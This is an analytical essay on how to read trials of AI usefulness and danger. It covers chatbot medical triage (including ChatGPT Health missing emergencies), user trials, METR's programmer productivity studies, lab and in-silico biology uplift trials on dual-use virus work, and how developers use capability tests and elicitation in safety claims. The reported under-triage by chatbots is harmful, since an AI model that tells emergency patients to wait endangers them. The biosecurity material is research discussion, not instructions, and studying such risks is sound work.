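Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026, with their prompt, ChatGPT Health repeatedly failed to send an asthma patient to the emergency room when three doctors thought it should. It made the same error with some patients who had laboratory signs of ketoacidosis. These failures were worth reporting because the product was already in public use. They also found that a banner with a suicide helpline appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The Australian experiments do not affect this result, because they tested models and the banner is part of the product. The Mount Sinai evidence does not support a general claim that the chatbot misses half of emergencies, or that real patients would fare at least as badly.

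OpenAI could fairly say that the test differed from normal use and that nobody should read 52 percent as a real-world error rate. But to call the result misleading about real-world performance, OpenAI needed evidence that real conversations go better, and it offered none in its press statements. The 60-case study doesn't provide that evidence either, because free text made its emergency results worse. By the same reasoning, if ChatGPT Health had passed every case, OpenAI could not have cited a single-message test as proof that the product was safe for patients in conversation.

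Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the format can substantially raise or lower a triage score, depending on the model and the case. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and all their exchanges ended after one answer, so they cannot say how often the product fails in use. They also tried a long instruction telling models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgent it is. In a single run with this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90 percent accuracy, the highest in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 67 percent. A patient is unlikely to write such an instruction, but a developer could build it into a product.

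The Mount Sinai group does not appear to have published a reply to the Australian work. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. OpenAI later reported that every GPT-5.6 model had outscored GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks. An overall score on that test doesn't show how often a model misses an emergency, or whether the January version would have done better in conversation.

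Other researchers still use the single-message format. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots for a triage level from A to D and a confidence rating. They under-triaged 23 emergencies, each time reporting high confidence, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the rating.

### What a scripted conversation would add

Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a multi-turn test in which the researchers write the patient's answers in advance. In the ketoacidosis case, for example, they would prepare a blood sugar reading of 320 and a high ketone result, and reveal each one only if the model asked for it or told the patient to measure it. The model would deserve its low score if it still advised waiting a day, but if it then sent the patient to the emergency room, its first conditional answer would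 have been a step towards the right decision.

A good version of the test would pair each emergency with a similar patient whose readings turn out to be normal. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by sending everyone to hospital, and ChatGPT Health already over-triaged most of the patients who could have stayed at home. The test would also record the advice after each turn, since some patients leave the conversation after the first.

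Fixed answers would give every model the same facts, so any difference in scores would come from the models' questions and advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead uses simulated patients, in more than 5,000 conversation turns in several languages. Simulated patients can be vague or adversarial in ways that are hard to script, but two models may then receive different accounts of the same illness. Neither method shows how real people describe their symptoms or whether they follow the advice, which requires trials with live users.

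A scripted test of the two disputed emergencies on ChatGPT Health itself would check OpenAI's reply directly. If allowing follow-up questions brought the errors close to zero, the ban on questions would account for most of the reported failure. If the chatbot still told the asthma patient with a raised carbon dioxide level to wait a day or two, OpenAI could no longer explain that error by saying the study didn't reflect normal use.

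## Randomised trials in which people use the model

Live users decide what to tell the model, what to ask it and whether to follow its advice, whereas a scripted conversation fixes what the patient says. Because live users do the eliciting, a poor result may come from the model, the user or the interaction between them.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the model. The groups should then be similar at the start, so any difference at the end that is too large to be due to chance must come from having the model.

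Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is how well it works under ideal use, from its effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. Under ideal use, for example, carefully chosen patients take every dose, while in ordinary use some patients forget their pills. A test in which experts choose the model's prompt is closer to measuring efficacy, and a trial with ordinary users is closer to measuring effectiveness.

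Researchers also have to decide whom to count. Suppose they assign a drug to 100 patients and only 50 take it. Of those 50, 40 recover, and of the other 50, 10 recover. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned the drug, so the recovery rate is 50 percent. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients who followed the instructions, so the rate is 80 percent. The 80 percent figure may overstate the drug's effect, because people who take every pill may be healthier or more careful than people who don't, and more of them might have recovered anyway. The same problem arises when someone answers a disappointing AI trial by pointing to the participants who used the model well, since they might also have done well without it.

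### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and answered as if they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included any of them.

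Three groups each had to consult a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
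| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, although the control group still succeeded less than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43 percent of all those choices were right, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

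On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial's results on identifying medical conditions support this. But its results on choosing the level of care, which determines what a patient does next, support only the weaker conclusion that using a model did not help.

The gap between the models' average of 94.9 percent when working alone and the participants' 34.5 percent may also overstate how much was lost when people used the models. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a relevant one. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could list several. The comparison with the control group is fairer in this respect because people wrote both sets of answers.

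Bean and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, so they measured the effect of telling people to use a model, whether or not they used it. The setting was only partly like ordinary use, because participants earned £2.25 for playing a patient and were not in pain or frightened.

### Where the right answers got lost

The table shows losses at two stages. For GPT-4o, the rate at which the model named a relevant condition fell by 29 percentage points when participants rather than researchers described the case. The rate at which participants named one in their final answers was at least another 31 points lower. Command R+ lost less at the first stage and more at the second.

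To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say. One seemed to withhold information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it.

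The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A good doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

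The second loss arose partly because many of the models' suggestions were wrong, not only because people ignored good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of them were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Tests without people did not predict these problems. The researchers collected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent. The simulated patients' results on a given scenario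 poorly predicted people's results on it.

### Whether newer models would help

The trial was published in a journal 16 months after the last participant finished, and by then all three models were old. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the trial's lead doctor, Rebecca Payne, said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". A trial of 2024 models can't establish that about 2026 models. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help real users.

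The objection is strongest for the level of care, which the models alone got wrong 44 percent of the time. They identified conditions correctly about 95 percent of the time, so better medical knowledge could have added at most about five points. A larger improvement in identifying conditions would have to come from asking better questions or giving clearer answers.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports tests of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, without users. Newer models were not more accurate overall than older ones at choosing a level of care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 78 percent of the time.

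In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted conversations each, all opening with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model recommended home care in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies recommended home care.

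The instruction did not fully solve the problem. One scripted patient blamed food poisoning for his vomiting but was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medication. The experiment was small and involved no real users, so it can't show that people would have made better decisions. But it suggests that the failure to gather information, which Bean and colleagues saw in their transcripts, persists in newer models than the ones they tested. It also suggests that a developer can reduce this failure without teaching users anything.

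A larger trial in China used a newer model, DeepSeek. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people took part between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned them either DeepSeek or a search engine. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* also lists comparisons with the participants' own first guesses, DeepSeek alone and doctors. The first guesses let the researchers measure how much the model changed each person's answer and whether the change improved it.

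### Doctors and medical students

Medical training does not guarantee that someone will get a model's best performance. Bean and colleagues cite a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. All had their usual resources, and some also had GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and so also scored higher than the doctors who used it.

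That comparison was uneven because the researchers had worked out a good prompt in advance for GPT-4's solo runs, while the doctors wrote their own prompts without any training in prompting. Better prompts might have helped, but the doctors would still have had to decide whether to give up their own diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a different one.

The gap also depends on the task. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases that required decisions about treatment and further tests rather than diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

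Medical students have gained much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, half of whom could use a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with a model were right, and none of the others were. All but three of the 68 had used language models before, which may have helped. But students also know less than doctors, so they had more to gain from a model even if they used it no better.

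These results do not show how much of the gap training would close. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to receive the model with a course in using it and others to receive only the model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a hospital trial with a similar design in which, before seeing a specialist, patients used a chatbot alone, used it with help from staff, or did not use it. If patients do as well alone as with help, lack of skill is probably not what limits the chatbot's benefit.

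Small trials can also miss real gains. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that its trial needed 35 doctors per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16-point difference. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power, and it plays the same role as s, the chance that a test reveals an ability that is there. By the same calculation, a trial of that size would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference. Detecting no difference would therefore be fairly good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

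### Experienced programmers and the question of practice

Researchers at METR have looked more closely at whether practice explains a poor result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

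The developers' tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent.

In tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it, and they did not use it in about one in six of the tasks whose recordings the researchers labelled. Becker and colleagues compared tasks by whether AI was allowed, so the result measures the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it. Having the option to use a tool should slow people down only if they misjudge when it helps, and the developers' estimates suggest that they did.

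Becker and colleagues found little evidence in their data that the slowdown came from too little practice with Cursor, although only 44 percent of the developers had used it before the trial. Developers with previous Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use.

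Only one developer had initially reported more than 50 hours of experience, and that developer worked about 25 percent faster with AI, which seemed to support the objection. After publication, a second developer corrected an earlier answer, telling the researchers that the true figure was more than 100 hours. This developer had worked more slowly with AI, and with both included, the estimated effect for highly experienced users was roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle the matter, and a speedup among heavy users would be ambiguous anyway, because they might have become worse at working without AI.

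Practice is only one part of elicitation. Becker and colleagues note that models in Cursor normally write no more than a few thousand tokens, and that running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best might have worked better. They say their trial does not rule out a speedup from better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. But earlier trials that reported speedups had also used few tokens, so low token use can't explain why this trial's result was different. The nature of the work probably mattered more. The developers knew their own projects so well that they had little to learn from a model, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

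The mistaken estimates also weaken a common defence of AI tools, that a skilled user can see how much they help. These developers had spent hours using the tools and still got the direction of the effect wrong. A user's report of being much faster is therefore weak evidence unless someone has timed the work.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

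| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the new figures as unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

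Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. If AI saves 40 percent of the time on half of 100 equally long tasks and nothing on the rest, the average saving is 20 percent. If developers hold back 30 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps, the average among the remaining 70 falls to about 11 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates speedups of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the context. Its overall figure of 20 percent relies on inputs set deliberately high to explore how much the missing developers and tasks might matter.

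The returning developers had more experience than in early 2025, but they also had better models and tools. The trial can't separate these effects, so the change in results doesn't show that the developers had needed more practice all along. METR believes, largely from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. That is a reasonable guess, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on such conversations for the size of the speedup.

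### Which claims the skill of users can rebut

It would be wrong to conclude from the British trial that GPT-4o could not recognise the ten conditions, and "the users were unskilled" would be a fair reply to that conclusion. It does not rebut the claim that GPT-4o failed to help ordinary adults choose the right care. The participants' skill was part of what the researchers set out to measure, and the public has no more training than they had. Similarly, a programmer who has mastered Cursor and works twice as fast with it does not refute METR's average for 16 developers in early 2025.

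The reply is stronger when future users will differ from the participants. A hospital that plans to train its doctors can reasonably discount a trial with untrained ones, but it needs a trial with trained doctors before it can claim a benefit. The developer of a public chatbot can't train every user, so if users leave out important symptoms, the developer has to make the chatbot ask for them.

Defenders of AI make the opposite mistake when they cite the models' 94.9 percent figure as evidence that patients will get good help. It measures something close to efficacy, and effectiveness in this trial was far lower.

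Trials of dangerous uses, such as the laboratory biology trial discussed in the next section, measure uplift in a similar way, but the average participant matters less in them than the few who gain most. Becker and colleagues estimated that some of their developers worked faster with AI, even though the group as a whole was slower. A trial of a dangerous use that found no average benefit could easily have too few participants to show that some people benefited.

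## A biology trial whose null result is read in both directions

In February 2026, the research nonprofit Active Site published a trial in which beginners spent eight weeks trying to learn laboratory techniques used in making viruses. Those who could consult AI models did no better overall than those who had only the internet. Readers can treat this as a failure study and conclude that AI is little help to a beginner in a laboratory, or use it in an inability argument and conclude that AI isn't yet bringing biological weapons within an amateur's reach.

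### Eight weeks in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

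Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main analysis counted only people who completed all three.

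Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
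| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people who succeeded with models and five who succeeded without them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference. But this comes from a per-protocol analysis, and Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

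Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people had completed the step with models than without. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps come in sequence, so a few extra people who start a task and keep going can put their group ahead at many steps.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. Their pilot work suggested that about 19 percent of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40 percent with them, and a trial with 150 participants would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. They expected 59 percent of the internet group to assemble the DNA and 42 percent to produce the virus, but only 18 and 12 percent did. Active Site acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could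 swing the result.

Hong and colleagues calculated from the success rate observed in the internet group that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have meant a success rate of about 12 percent, which is nine or ten people with models instead of five.

The earlier calculation works here with the trial's power in place of s, except that it must also allow for false positives. Suppose a reader thinks models are equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A trial like this will miss a doubling 64 percent of the time, and it will correctly find nothing about 95 percent of the time if models make no difference. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22 percent.

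The counts are somewhat more informative than the result "not significant", because the group with models did slightly worse, with four successes against five. Taking these counts into account lowers the two figures to about 30 and 14 percent. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from this baseline.

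Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The probability of at least some benefit was 86 percent. The pooled figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers designed the analysis after they had seen how few people succeeded. The figure also depends more on the easier tasks, which had enough successes to be informative but were not the tasks that stopped most people.

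### Poor prompting or poor advice

The obvious objection to this null result is that the novices did not know how to use the models, and there is some evidence for it. Everyone received four hours of general training in using AI, with no examples from the tasks. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the models could analyze photographs of cells or equipment. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In the medical terms used earlier, the trial measured effectiveness among untrained users, not efficacy.

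On the other hand, the participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. If the only problem had been too little use, heavier users should have done better.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. The estimate for heavier use leaned towards a benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but its interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants could also have used the models heavily without prompting them well. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that effective use may take more skill than participants had gained from four hours of training and eight weeks of practice.

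Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to the models came to think they were less helpful, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Nine months later, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them. This planning can be done entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

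Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, 56 were originally counted as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 percent. That is an upper estimate, because the participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench too. Measuring the 12 successes against all 56 had made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle.

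Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled badly written prompts much less well. More skilled users might have gotten better answers in 2025, but underelicitation doesn't explain the whole failure, because the models themselves were limited. Newer models also seem to require less skill from users. The reanalysis gives a reason to expect more uplift from them, but it doesn't measure uplift, because it did not test whether novices could follow the advice successfully.

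### Much larger gains on a computer

A trial published the same month had nearly the opposite main result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants could also use. The others had only the internet.

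The paper's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28 percent, novices without them scored 5 percent, and experts with the internet but no AI scored 22 percent.

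The models often did better still when they worked alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 28% | 21% (best), 11% (average) |

On the first two tests, people using the models fell well short of what the models could do, much as Bean and colleagues found with medical advice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants did not get the best available help from the models, and found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the last row, people seem to have improved on the models, but this is doubtful evidence because a few participants found the questions from that test posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

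In one set of tasks, a virus design problem, novices with models scored 53 percent and novices without them scored 58 percent. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and the models' advantage disappeared once people no longer had to find that key source.

Both trials tested how easily a novice can acquire *dual-use* knowledge, which can serve either research or weapons. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats them as the most rigorous attempts yet to test the danger experimentally. Their results are compatible because the tasks differed. The computer trial required only a correct answer, so a novice could succeed by copying what the model wrote. In the laboratory trial, a participant who had an answer still had to keep cells alive for weeks.

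Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against treating one kind of evidence as if it were the other. Spotting errors planted in published laboratory instructions does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. Likewise, a null result in the lab does not show that the models lacked the knowledge, and the computer trial is good evidence that they had a lot of it.

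### How forecasters and critics read the result

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

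| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, which is true of the success rates they predicted. But the virologists' two medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, close to the pooled estimate. The virologists' main mistake was to think the work was easy for beginners, with or without a model.

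The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. They had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. The median rose to 0.7 percent when they were asked to suppose that a repeat in 2026 found 25 percent success with models and 5 percent without. It is reasonable for a large positive result to change estimates more than this null result did, because a trial with low power will often miss a real effect but will seldom produce a fivefold difference by chance.

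Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, thinks it shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he doesn't think it can be the only basis for judging risk. He says people may be slow to learn how to use a new model, and outside developers may take months to build useful tools around it. Either would make the trial understate the risk. He also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. This one may overstate them somewhat, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the process into separate tasks, so someone who succeeded there might still fail alone.

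Righetti mainly recommends repeating such trials about twice a year. Four leading models came out while this trial was running, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Running trials after release makes sense only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which it can't do once it has published a model's parameters. Meanwhile, benchmarks are becoming less useful for ruling out danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some of the harder ones still are.

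Others object to taking comfort in the novices' inexperience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people treat two kinds of unwritten know-how as one. Expert judgment takes years to acquire, but routine laboratory skills take weeks, and they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The trial partly supports this argument. With no teacher and no AI, 55 percent of the internet group learned to grow cells, but very few managed the other two core tasks in the time allowed.

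Some critics think that novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, so models may give such people dangerous help well before a trial of novices would detect the risk. Righetti agrees that the trial covered only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts, though experts are harder to recruit and vary more in what they already know.

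No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have come out. The forecasters expected such a trial to show little change. Their median prediction was 7 percent success with models in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the models' advice had been wrong in 2025 and how much it had improved since. Those findings are a good reason to expect a higher success rate.

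### What a consistent reader may conclude

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk", or what people could do with better tools built around the models. Anyone who accepts that warning must also accept that the results don't estimate the best a laboratory could get from AI.

| | Usefulness | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Mid-2025 models did not make beginners several times more likely to finish this work in eight weeks. | The same, for beginners who would misuse the skills. |
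| **Likely but unproven** | The models gave a modest benefit, mostly in the earlier steps. | The same benefit would bring some beginners a little closer to a dangerous skill. |
| **Still possible** | The models doubled the odds of finishing. | The same. |
| **Not supported** | AI is no use in a laboratory, or no use to trained biologists. | AI gives no help to anyone who wants to make a biological weapon. |

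Readers who blame the null result on untrained users, and so expect a well-taught student to gain much more, should expect a well-taught attacker to gain much more too. Those who think laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach may find the result reassuring about weapons, but they should then expect modest gains for honest beginners as well. Anyone who cites the trial to show that AI is overrated in science can't also dismiss it when a developer cites it to show that a model is safe.

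The two judgments can still differ. A university might reasonably decide that a success rate 1.4 times as high isn't worth the price of a model, while someone worried about weapons could be alarmed by the same gain, because one success could do enormous harm.

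## Capability tests in developers' safety claims

Active Site's trial took eight weeks and covered one kind of harm. A developer with only days to decide whether to release a model relies mostly on faster tests and may cite the model's failures on them as evidence that release is safe.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't help an amateur hacker shut down a power company. The argument has five steps, shown here with invented figures.

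| Step | In the example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | An amateur uses the model to shut down a power company | Attackers use the model for a harm that nobody tested |
| Choose a stand-in task | Break into 20 practice networks | The real attack doesn't need the skill that the practice networks test |
| Elicit | Give the model hacking tools and one attempt at each network; it breaks into 4 | With ten attempts at each, it would break into 12 |
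| Compare with a threshold | The developer considers 10 or more dangerous | Nobody has shown that 9 is safe |
| Add a margin | Allow for 3 more as outsiders improve the tools, making 7 | Outsiders' improvements add more than 3 |

Underelicitation directly affects the third step and also the margin, which is a guess about how much more other people will get out of the model after release. If the model could have broken into 12 networks and the test missed 8 of them, a margin of 3 is too small.

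Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that the other steps assume the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and that success at the stand-in task is necessary for success at the real one. If the model could write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, its failure on the practice networks is weak evidence of safety, however hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

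The uncertainties in these assumptions compound. Suppose the testers have a 90 percent chance of considering the right harm, then a 90 percent chance of choosing a good stand-in for it, and then a 90 percent chance of eliciting the ability. The whole procedure would detect a dangerous model only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). By the formula given earlier, a reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model was dangerous should still see a 21 percent chance after it fails the test. Counting only the elicitation step would give 9 percent.

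Some proxy tests resemble the real harm more closely than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model, much as Active Site's participants did. Multiple-choice tests are cheaper but require more assumptions about how the results relate to real harm.

### Standing in for attackers and for the model itself

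The Redwood Research post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that sets an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a particular setting. If a model fails a test, the developer can't set such a limit without also arguing that nobody will elicit more capability from the model than the testers did. The post distinguishes two forms of this argument.

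Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could achieve by prompting the model, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. The developer compares its testers with the likely attackers. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the group of lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model. The developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, such as when outsiders publish a better scaffold, and can still respond to a bad result as long as the model stays on its own servers.

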